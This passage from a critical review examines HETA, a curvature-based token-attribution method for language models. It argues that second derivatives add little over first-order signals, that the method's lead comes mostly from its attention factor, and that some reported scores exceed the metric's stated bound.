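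Second derivatives would not help in their example either, because the function is flat around (0, 0) and its curvature there is zero. Replacing either feature with zero, one of the masks they suggest, changes nothing because both are already zero. HETA would therefore also score both features zero. Pramanik and colleagues mention a smooth function, $\log(1 + e^z)$, as another case where gradients vanish. At $z = -10$, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045, so the curvature is no easier to detect than the slope.

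Their experiments are a separate matter, since a method can work well for reasons other than the ones its designers give. In one test they ranked the tokens of 2,000 examples, patched the tokens' contributions and measured the fall in the correct word's log-probability. The table gives the rank correlation between scores and measured effects for two language models, with 6 billion and 70 billion parameters:

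| Method | GPT-J 6B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| HETA | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Causal tracing, which ranks tokens by interventions | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| HETA without the attention factor $M_i$ | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Attention rollout, which uses attention weights alone | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Token gradients | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Token gradients came last on both models. However, without its attention factor, HETA loses 0.25 of its 0.37 lead over them on GPT-J, so curvature is not the main reason for its advantage in this test. In another comparison, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the second derivatives with squared gradients, which lowered a measure of how well the scores identify influential tokens from 0.61 to 0.52 and cut the running time from 455 to 240 seconds per thousand examples. Second derivatives seem to help, but a first-order version keeps most of the performance.

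The comparison with Integrated Gradients is harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues built passages that combine an irrelevant story with a scientific fact, and scored each method by its share of attribution on the fact minus its share on the story. They normalise the shares to add up to 1, so the score can't exceed 1. Yet they report scores between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA, and between −0.41 and −0.28 for Integrated Gradients. The HETA scores can't be on the scale they define, so the size of HETA's lead in this test is unknown.
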